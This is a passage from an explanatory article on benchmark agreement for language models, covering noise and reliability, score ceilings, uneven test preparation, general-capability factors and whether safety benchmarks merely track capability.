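To rule out score ceilings as the cause of the decline, they rescaled every benchmark to the same variance within each window, and the decline became clearer. Rescaling prevents a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating ED, but it doesn't undo range restriction, because a window of models with nearly equal overall strength still has a small S relative to P.

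They attribute the rise in ED at the top to different training philosophies, since some developers concentrate on reasoning and others on following instructions or on knowledge. Such profile diversity is a plausible cause, whereas a wider capability spread among the strongest models would normally have lowered ED. Among the weakest models, ED could be high because many of them are close to guessing on the harder benchmarks, which would make their scores there mostly noise. ED could be low in between because many of those models are fine-tunes of a few base models. Counting the model families in each window would test this.

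Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Perlitz and colleagues found this pattern, so overall strength alone doesn't determine how well benchmarks agree. In a smaller experiment, Sha and Zhao added one randomly chosen agent from an earlier period to a group of recent agents tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. ED rose in 86% of the trials.

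## How noise, score ceilings and test-specific training distort agreement

Two benchmarks can test the same ability and still have a low correlation, because noise in the scores changes the order of the models. Score ceilings, differences in how people run the tests, and training aimed at one benchmark can also lower the correlation.

### Spearman's attenuation formula

Besides his rank coefficient, Spearman worked out how much noise lowers a correlation, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. It depends on each benchmark's reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models and not noise. If V is the variance of the real differences and E the variance of the noise, then

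reliability = V / (V + E)

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The true correlation is the one we would see between the two benchmarks, for the same models, if neither benchmark's scores contained noise. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the square root of their product is about 0.75. Two tests of exactly the same ability would then have an observed correlation of only 0.75, and an observed correlation of 0.6 would indicate a true correlation of 0.8.

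The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the formula and notes that it assumes unrelated errors. If a poor connection cut off one model's answers on both benchmarks, for example, the shared error could raise the correlation instead of lowering it. The textbook also notes that more observations don't reduce the gap between the observed and the true correlation. Testing more models therefore gives a more precise estimate of a value that is still too low. Adding items or repeating runs would bring that value closer to the true correlation.

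The formula is exact for Pearson's r if its assumptions hold, but it is only a guide for rank correlations. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies it to Spearman's rho, states this limitation, and reports the observed values and reliabilities next to the corrected ones. With the reliabilities above, an observed correlation of 0.8 would become 1.07 after correction, which is impossible for a correlation. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting such a value as 1.0. He also warns that corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones and are not suited to hypothesis tests.

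The corrected correlation is more relevant to how much two benchmarks measure the same thing than to whether one is redundant, because anyone predicting one benchmark's results from the other's has only the noisy scores.

### The same test in two model populations

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each item on a 200-item test, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points, so the noise variance E is 12.5. In a mixed population where true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, V is 225 and reliability is 225/237.5, or about 0.95. Among closely matched models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, V is 9 and reliability is 9/21.5, or about 0.42.

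Two such tests of the same ability would have a correlation of about 0.95 in the mixed population and 0.42 among the close rivals. The tests are the same in both cases, but the real differences among the close rivals are smaller than the noise. This is one reason correlations fall when the models compared are closer in capability.

The table shows the reliability for other spreads and test lengths, again with scores around 50%.

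| Standard deviation of real differences | 200 items | 500 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 6 points | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 3 points | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 1 point | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic when all models take the same items, because an unusually hard set lowers every model's score and so has little effect on the order. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference between two similar models is usually about as large as that of a single score, whereas it would be 1.4 times as large if the two errors were independent. If this finding holds here, only about half of the noise variance affects the ranking, and the reliability among the close rivals would be 0.59 instead of 0.42.

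### Estimating reliability

A common way to estimate reliability is to split a benchmark's items into two random halves, score every model on both and correlate the two sets of scores. Each half is noisier than the whole test, so the Spearman–Brown formula converts a correlation of r between the halves into an estimated reliability of 2r / (1 + r) for the whole test. If the halves correlate at 0.8, the estimated reliability is 0.89.

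*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) used the same method on human ratings, which it compared with language models' ratings across occupations. When it split the human raters into two groups, the groups' average ratings for each occupation correlated at only 0.049, which gives a reliability of 0.093. At that reliability, even a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with the human averages at no more than about 0.30. For broader families of occupations, reliability was 0.73 and the cap would be about 0.85. According to the paper, these caps depend on the formula's assumptions, and the reliability estimate is itself uncertain.

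Researchers can also measure the cap for ranks directly, without the formula. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool that retrieves test items relevant to a given skill, and compares the model ranking on those items with the ranking on a reference set. To see how much disagreement a small number of items would cause by itself, the paper drew equally small samples from the reference set and compared their rankings with each other and with the full ranking. On most tasks these rankings were fairly stable, so noise alone didn't explain why the retrieved items disagreed with the reference. Sun and colleagues used a similar comparison when they lowered their cut-off because test splits didn't agree perfectly with themselves.

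### Noise between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a different score each time it takes a test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, testing three models in 12 set-ups and running each set-up ten times. A set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points.

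Runs still varied when the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, was set to zero. In one case, two runs of the same model were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run searched a specific file and the other searched a whole folder. The run that searched the file ended with a broken program, while the other fixed the bug.

If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a model that is truly 2 points better than another would score lower in about 17% of comparisons that use one run per model. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

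Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than total scores do. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, found that 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero. The score on one project fell from 30% to 0%. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent benchmark, half of the 32 test cases had mixed results across five runs of one model. But many of the changes cancelled out, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100.

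Repeating a test reveals only part of its noise. Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Two benchmarks contain different questions, so data noise lowers their correlation however many times they are run. When Wang compared similar models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging several runs can reduce the total noise substantially. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging lowers the smallest statistically significant difference between two typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

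Training also adds noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, scores on the science questions of ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points. The paper defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the final checkpoints' scores, and its signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a set of similarly sized models. It divides both by the average score.

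They then used models trained on 25 different collections of text to check whether the collections ranked in the same order for small models as for larger ones. Across benchmarks, neither signal nor noise alone predicted how many pairs of collections would keep their order, but the ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation. This fits the reliability formula, in which the effect of a given amount of noise depends on how much the models differ. However, they compared small and large models on the same benchmark, not two different benchmarks.

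More questions don't always make a benchmark better at separating models. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full test. Poor questions may be one cause. Of 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, half were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios.

### Ceilings, floors and ties

As scores approach 100%, the real differences between models shrink faster than random error does. Suppose all 200 items are equally hard and the close rivals now average 98% instead of 50%. The standard error falls from 3.5 points to 1. If the ratios between the models' odds of success stay the same, the standard deviation of the real differences falls from 3 points to about 0.24. Reliability drops from 0.42 to 0.05, so the ranking is almost entirely luck. A saturated benchmark can therefore correlate weakly with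 a harder test of the same ability.

The same happens when scores are near 0%. Heineman and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict how models with one billion would rank on Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They ordered 51% of pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. They then measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer, which can vary even among models that solve almost no problems. With this measure, they ordered 90% of pairs correctly.

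Guessing raises the floor on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that guesses every answer scores 25% on average, and on 200 items its score has a standard error of about 3 points. Models that only guess would therefore still get different ranks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes benchmarks that correct for guessing by treating the chance score as the baseline. If every item has the same number of options, this correction only shifts and stretches the scale, so scores are easier to interpret but the ranking, including any differences due to luck, stays the same.

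Exact ties can lower a correlation even if the benchmarks never contradict each other. Suppose benchmark A ranks six models from 1 to 6, while B gives the best three 100% and ranks the others as A does. Twelve of the 15 pairs are in the same order, none is reversed and three are tied on B. Rho, with average ranks for the tied models, is 0.94, and the simple version of tau is 0.80. A version called tau-b, which adjusts for ties, is

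tau-b = (C − D) / √(pairs not tied on A × pairs not tied on B)

Here tau-b is 12 / √(15 × 12), or 0.89. When using tau-b, analysts can also count two models as tied if the difference between their scores is not statistically significant, which keeps chance differences from counting as disagreements.

### Scores from different test conditions

Public tables often combine scores obtained with different prompts, tools or reasoning budgets (the amount of text a model may produce before it answers). If one model had a web browser only on benchmark A and another had one only on benchmark B, the browser alone could make the benchmarks rank them differently.

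Bjarnason and colleagues show how large such effects can be. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. With a minimal scaffold, nano-agent, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. With another scaffold, R2E-Gym, they solved 34.9% and 34.4%. Changing the temperature also reversed the order of two models on R2E-Gym. At the temperatures recommended by their developers, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% and Qwen3-32B solved 23.9%, but at temperature zero DeepSWE-preview solved 19.2% and Qwen3-32B solved 22.3%.

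These differences recur whenever someone repeats the test under the same conditions, so both benchmarks can look highly reliable across repeated runs while the comparison between them is still distorted. A better check is to use one scaffold for all models, or to compare several scaffolds on the same model. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, includes comparisons of different scaffolds on the same model. Its 2.1 version also requires at least five public trials per task.

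### Uneven preparation for a test

DeepSWE-preview had another advantage on R2E-Gym because its developers had trained it with that scaffold. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean including data relevant to a task in a model's training, such as many multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice exam. This isn't cheating, as training on the test questions would be, but it can make one family of models look better than another merely because it had more practice. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, older and newer models followed the same relationship between scale and performance after the researchers adjusted for this practice.

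If developers prepare their models for different benchmarks, the rankings will disagree even if the benchmarks depend on the same underlying ability. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested what happens when every model gets the same preparation. They used 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training questions for five passes, tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They then tested each of the 1,464 resulting models on the test questions of the benchmark it was trained for.

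The average Kendall's tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the share of model pairs that two benchmarks order differently fell from about 24% to 12%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, had been an outlier, but its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

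Sampling noise explains little of the original disagreement. With statistically insignificant differences counted as ties, average tau-b was 0.58 before training and 0.77 after. On benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, training raised tau from 0.51 to 0.80. Showing each model five worked examples in the prompt, a weaker form of preparation, raised the average over all benchmarks only to 0.61.

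The result still depends heavily on the model population:

| Models compared | Average tau, direct testing | Average tau, after training |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Under 1 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Training increased agreement in every size group, but much of the 0.76 comes from comparing very small models with much larger ones. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks would still order 36% of model pairs differently after training. Some groups contain few models, so their values are uncertain.

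The choice of benchmarks may also have raised agreement. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt left out five on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training. They dropped a sixth, Paws-EN, because its ranking correlated negatively with nearly all the others, which they attribute to an unusual prompt. The average of 0.76 therefore describes benchmarks on which this kind of training usually works.

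### A version that needs no training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute data can affect the result. When Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on four different datasets, its accuracy on a 500-problem mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. They propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, in two stages:

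1. The model practises on the single question to learn the format of the task.
2. It answers the benchmark's own questions 32 times each, and its most common answer to a question counts as correct. The model gets a reward whenever it gives that answer, so this stage doesn't use the real answers.

After this training, the Spearman correlation between GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. GSM8K and a close variant of it ranked the models similarly both before and after the training. Choosing a different first question changed accuracy by less than one point. In a timing test, the method took 6.6 times as long as direct testing, while ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

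Wang and Heckel checked whether training on the test questions fits a model to those particular questions. They trained models on half of a test and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half. The method's first stage can be essential. Without it, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers on a medical benchmark, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority. The method doesn't suit programming tasks, where agreement between answers is a poor guide to correctness. The evidence that the method brings rankings closer together comes from only three mathematics benchmarks.

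Wang and Heckel also found that several specially trained mathematics models, which had led their base model by 27 points on average, lost almost all of that advantage after the procedure. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, however, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But the original scores came from other papers, so different test conditions may account for part of the change. Familiarity does not easily explain, for example, why one Llama model fell from a reported 50.0% to 46.3% after the extra training.

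### Present and potential ability

Agreement after equal training can be better evidence that two benchmarks depend on the same underlying ability, because the training removes one reason for their rankings to differ. But the scores then measure how well a model does after learning the task, which may differ from how well it does now. A model that already knows medicine is more useful to a hospital than one that could learn it, even if the two would score equally after training.

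Fine-tuning itself may also create some of the agreement, for instance if larger models learn more from the same data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt argue against this using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Among base models, perplexity before fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with benchmark rankings afterward, so the later rankings reflect something that was already present. But that could largely be model size, which varied widely. Among models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51.

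The researchers don't propose to replace direct testing, and some companies don't easily allow others to fine-tune their models. Direct testing gives the relevant correlation for someone who wants to skip a benchmark when choosing a finished model, because uneven preparation will affect the next model's scores too. A company that plans to fine-tune whichever model it chooses has more reason to use the correlation after training. If its candidates all have about 7 billion parameters, the relevant average is 0.28 rather than 0.76.

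## General capability as a shared cause of agreement

Two benchmarks can rank models alike even if they test quite different things, because a stronger model tends to do better on almost everything. This overall strength, called general capability, plays the same role as age in the school example. If we know how strongly each benchmark depends on general capability, we can calculate how much the two would agree for that reason alone.

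### Expected agreement in a one-factor model

The calculation comes from intelligence research. In 1904, Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, g, as the explanation. For AI models, the same idea gives

score on A = a × G + specific part

where G is general capability and *a*, the loading, measures how strongly benchmark A depends on it. If the scores and G all have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the loading is also the correlation between A and G. The specific part contains everything else that affects the score, including noise. If the specific parts of A and B are unrelated to each other, then

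correlation between A and B = a × b

Suppose a coding test, A, has a loading of 0.9 on general capability and a medical knowledge test, B, has a loading of 0.85. Their expected correlation is 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77, even though they have nothing else in common.

Loadings, like correlations, depend on which AI models are compared. In the earlier statistical model of overall strength (S) and benchmark-specific departures (P), the loading is S / √(S² + P²). This is 0.95 for general-purpose models spanning many generations and 0.71 for recent models with different strengths.

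### Partial correlation

The partial correlation, which removed the effect of model size for MATH and MuSR, can remove the effect of general capability in the same way. If r_AB is the correlation between the benchmarks, and r_AG and r_BG are their correlations with general capability, then

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_BG²))

The numerator is the observed correlation minus the correlation that the one-factor model predicts. The denominator rescales this difference to the variation that general capability leaves unexplained. If the observed correlation between the coding and medical tests were 0.80, the numerator would be 0.80 − 0.765 = 0.035 and the denominator would be √(0.19 × 0.2775) = 0.23. The partial correlation would be about 0.15, so the benchmarks would have little in common beyond general capability.

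The result is sensitive to errors in the loadings. With loadings of 0.85 and 0.80 instead, the same observed correlation would leave a partial correlation of 0.38, and with 0.92 and 0.88 it would leave −0.05. When general capability explains most of the variation in both benchmarks, researchers need precise loadings to tell whether the two share anything beyond it.

### The physical-AI audit

Navasardyan and Davtyan made this adjustment for their 51 models and 12 physical-AI benchmarks. The average rho between pairs of benchmarks was 0.487, and no pair was negatively correlated. The benchmarks might agree because they all require physical skills, such as judging where objects are, or because they all reflect a model's general capability. Scores on the 12 benchmarks alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because any common factor estimated from them would include shared physical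 skills as well as general capability.

Navasardyan and Davtyan compared 12 physical benchmarks with nine general measures that don't target spatial understanding, including exam questions, tests of reading text in images and ratings from human votes. The first principal component of the physical benchmarks accounted for 55.2% of their variance. Across 32 models, it had a rho of 0.95 with the first component of the general measures, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.97. Even MMLU-Pro, which contains no images, had a rho of 0.87 with the physical component, although only 16 models had scores for both. The models with published sizes range from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters, and this wide spread probably raises all these correlations.

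They then removed the part of each physical benchmark that the outside component could predict, and correlated what was left. The average absolute correlation fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs with a correlation above 0.5 fell from 34 to six, out of 66. The table shows the pairs they single out. Its second-to-last column uses estimates for missing outside scores, while the last column repeats the adjustment for the 32 models with at least four of the nine outside scores.

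| Pair of benchmarks | Raw rho | After removing general capability | 32 models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench (spatial relations, basic visual perception) | 0.876 | 0.784 | 0.836 |
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench (pointing to places in an image) | 0.860 | 0.801 | 0.773 |
| ERQA and MindCube (reasoning for robots, combining several views) | 0.656 | 0.613 | 0.658 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.729 | 0.197 | −0.095 |
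| ERQA and CV-Bench | 0.725 | 0.243 | −0.055 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK (spatial reasoning in video, perception across images) | 0.002 | −0.363 | −0.425 |

The top three pairs keep most of their correlation. Navasardyan and Davtyan conclude that EmbSpatial and CV-Bench measure the same specific ability, and that the two pointing tests also measure the same ability as each other. The answer format may also contribute to the correlation between the pointing tests. They are the only two of the 12 tests that ask for image coordinates instead of multiple-choice answers, so a model that is good at producing coordinates has an advantage on both.

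ERQA's raw correlations with EmbSpatial and CV-Bench are substantial but mostly disappear after the adjustment. ERQA has a higher raw correlation with EmbSpatial (0.729) than with MindCube (0.656), but of these two pairs, only ERQA and MindCube show clear evidence of specific overlap.

VSI-Bench and BLINK scores are uncorrelated before adjusting for general capability and negatively correlated (−0.363) afterward. Navasardyan and Davtyan interpret this as a trade-off among models of equal general capability. Such a result is unsurprising given the formula for partial correlation. Two benchmarks that each have a correlation of 0.5 with general capability, but none with each other, have a partial correlation of −0.33. The evidence for this particular trade-off is also weak. Only 41 models have a BLINK score, and with so few, about one in 66 unrelated pairs of benchmarks would have a correlation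 at least this far from zero by chance.

The audit concludes that roughly half of the agreement between the benchmarks comes from general capability, but a partial correlation doesn't measure the share of the raw correlation that remains after controlling for it. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.876 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.65 with general capability. General capability then accounts for 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 of their correlation, or nearly half, yet the partial correlation is still 0.79. Sampling error also keeps an average of absolute correlations above zero. With 51 models, the average would be about 0.11 even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

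### Predicting each benchmark from the rest

Several benchmarks together may predict another benchmark even when none of them closely matches it. Navasardyan and Davtyan predicted each benchmark from the other 11 with ridge regression, which keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. They left out one model at a time and predicted its score from a formula fitted to the other models.

The predictions explained 73% of the variance in Where2Place, 72% in RefSpatial-Bench and 71% in ERQA, but only 38% in BLINK, 35% in RoboSpatial and 32% in RealWorldQA. The median was just under half. General capability helps with all these predictions, so a high percentage alone doesn't show that another benchmark tests the same specific skill.

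Noise can also cause a low percentage, as Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge, but having too few questions is not a plausible reason for BLINK's low figure. BLINK has 3,807 questions, so the standard error of a score is below one point, while the standard deviation between models is 12 points. Differences in test conditions could still lower the figure, because most scores in the table come from different developers' reports.

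They also checked whether near-duplicate benchmarks affect a leaderboard. They ranked the models by average score, then replaced each of the two closest pairs of benchmarks with the average of its two scores and ranked the models again. Of the 51 models, 22 moved by three or more places. MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight, while GPT-4o rose nine and Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight.

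General capability explains little of this movement, because it affects every benchmark in both averages. The averages differ mainly in how much weight they give specific abilities. Pointing, for example, fell from two twelfths of the original average to one tenth of the new one, which helps models that are weak at pointing but strong elsewhere. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't present the new ranking as the correct one, since merging benchmarks is itself a choice.

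### From three factors to one

Researchers look for general capability with factor analysis, which estimates how many hidden factors could produce the correlations among a set of tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues applied factor analysis to 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together these explained 82% of the variance.

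The correlations between the three factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, and all three factors were stronger in larger models. But the factors didn't always increase together, because models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. With so few models, the statistical fit was poor. One common index of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

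Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The correlations among 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human intelligence tests. A general factor explained about 66% of the variance.

Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge. The choice of tests probably made the general factor look stronger, because nine of the 12 tests consisted of MMLU questions. They mention the narrow range of tests as a limitation. The general factor had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the models' number of parameters.

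In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that a dominant factor of this kind is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. On data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, this model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis by measures that penalise complexity, and it removed the dominant factor. But size doesn't account for all the agreement, since adjusting the scores for it lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data only from 0.64 to 0.48, according to *One Capability or Many?*.

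*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a dominant factor, which explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Every loading was above 0.76, so the one-factor model predicts a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two of the benchmarks. The paper infers that many of the benchmarks measure the same construct, but the loadings would also be high if the benchmarks measured different constructs that improve together.

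*One Capability or Many?* uses release date instead of size, because developers of frontier models rarely publish parameter counts. Across the 96 models with complete scores, the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the variance the benchmarks share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop included zero.

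The standard tests found only one factor in these data, but with linear prediction methods, three factors predicted scores slightly better than a simple average did. The study predicted each of four economic benchmarks, which test professional and agentic work, from the other 11 benchmarks. The average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and the three factors explained 81%. The gain was similar for the other eight benchmarks. With tree-based methods, which were less accurate overall, the average predicted better than the three factors. The study therefore offers modest evidence of additional structure, and it found no separate factor for economic tasks.

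### What Epoch AI calls "Claudiness"

Epoch AI also found one large component, which captured about half the variance in its benchmark data. The component's weights were all positive and fairly similar across benchmarks. A second component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics.

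Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. It reflects a difference in relative strengths between models of similar overall ability. Epoch AI attributes this difference to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

Besides being borderline, the result calls for caution because Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which could exaggerate patterns shared by models from one developer. The analysis also covers models only up to GPT-5, and newer Claude models may have a different profile. Still, the component is consistent with the small gain from extra factors in *One Capability or Many?*, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise found two factors useful for predicting missing scores in BenchPress.

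### Safety tests that track capability

A safety benchmark should provide information that measures of general capability don't. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks do. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance, as a capabilities score. They then computed the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, after reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

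| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Rho with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists human-written attacks on its safeguards | −0.31 |
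| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but its scores mostly follow the models' general capability.

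How a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Ren and colleagues scored the same models' calibration on MMLU in two ways. Root-mean-square calibration error, which measures only that match, had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, a common alternative, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so comparing models by Brier score largely compares their accuracy.

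The one-factor formula predicts that general capability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.82 × 0.81 = 0.66 between ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and about −0.55 between ETHICS and Sycophancy. Two safety benchmarks may therefore agree because scores on both rise with capability, or disagree because scores on only one of them do.

With 26 models, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval around Discrim-Eval's 0.33 correlation with capability runs from about −0.08 to 0.64, so the true correlation may be stronger. The models ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide range would strengthen both positive and negative correlations. Newer models may give different results, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how much such a correlation can change when more models are added.

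Ren and colleagues interpret a high correlation with general capability as a sign that a safety benchmark probably measures capability rather than a distinct safety attribute, though they point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. For a benchmark like ETHICS, however, a high correlation could arise either because it tests general capability or because it tests moral knowledge that stronger models happen to have.

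### Problems with removing general capability

Ren and colleagues kept the safety benchmarks out of their capabilities score, and Navasardyan and Davtyan used outside measures. If researchers instead estimate general capability from the same benchmarks they want to compare, the correlations that remain after controlling for it are too low.

In the simplest case, general capability is the average of k standardised benchmarks, and the residual is a model's score on one benchmark minus its own average. Each model's residuals add up to zero, which pushes the correlations down just as grouping models by their total score does. The variance of their sum is also zero. If the residuals on every benchmark have the same variance v and an average correlation of c, then

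k × v + k × (k − 1) × v × c = 0, and so c = −1 / (k − 1)

The average correlation is therefore −0.25 for five benchmarks and −0.09 for 12, whatever the benchmarks test.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) studied five benchmarks across 19 models. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.82, and the first principal component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed that component, seven of the ten correlations were negative and the average was −0.24. He takes the negative correlations as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the component gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so removing it would produce an average of about −0.25 through arithmetic alone.

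Krakauer also adjusted the scores for release date, which doesn't depend on the benchmarks. All ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71. The correlation between GSM8K (mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (science) was −0.80 after he removed the component and 0.47 after he adjusted for date. The apparent trade-off between the two benchmarks therefore depends on the adjustment method.

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, can partly correct for this by comparing each residual correlation with the average of all of them instead of with zero. *A comparison of the polytomous Rasch analysis output of RUMM2030 and R* mentions a limit of 0.2 above the average. Two of Krakauer's pairs clearly exceed that limit: MATH with GPQA Diamond, at 0.59, and GSM8K with the programming problems of HumanEval, at 0.53. Even these values are uncertain, because they are based on only 19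 models.

Outside measures avoid the arithmetic problem, but because they contain errors, controlling for them does not fully remove the effect of general capability. Suppose the coding and medical tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.85 on general capability and nothing else in common, so that their correlation is 0.77. If the outside index has a correlation of only 0.9 with true general capability, its correlations with the two tests will be 0.81 and 0.77, and the partial correlation between the tests will be 0.38 instead of zero. Some of the correlation that remained in the physical-AI audit could have this cause, because many models lacked some of the nine outside scores.

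Even a perfect adjustment for general capability can remove overlap that matters. If two tests of broad reasoning had scores consisting only of general capability and noise, their partial correlation would be zero, although they measure the same construct. A low partial correlation therefore means that two benchmarks share little beyond general capability, which may be what both were designed to measure.

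### Agreement without a single ability

A general factor can arise even if no single ability causes it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed such an explanation for human intelligence, which *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* calls the bonds model. In this model, each mental test draws on a sample of many small elements, or bonds, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

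Suppose the elements are unrelated and equally important, and that test A uses a share p of them and test B a share q, both chosen at random. On average, the tests have a share pq of all the elements in common, so their expected correlation is

pq / √(p × q) = √p × √q

This has the same form as the one-factor model, with √p and √q as the loadings. If A uses 81% of the elements and B uses 72%, the correlation is 0.76, almost the same as with loadings of 0.9 and 0.85. So we can't tell from a table of correlations whether one ability or thousands of small ones produced it. For a language model, the elements might include tracking a long text, doing arithmetic and following a required format.

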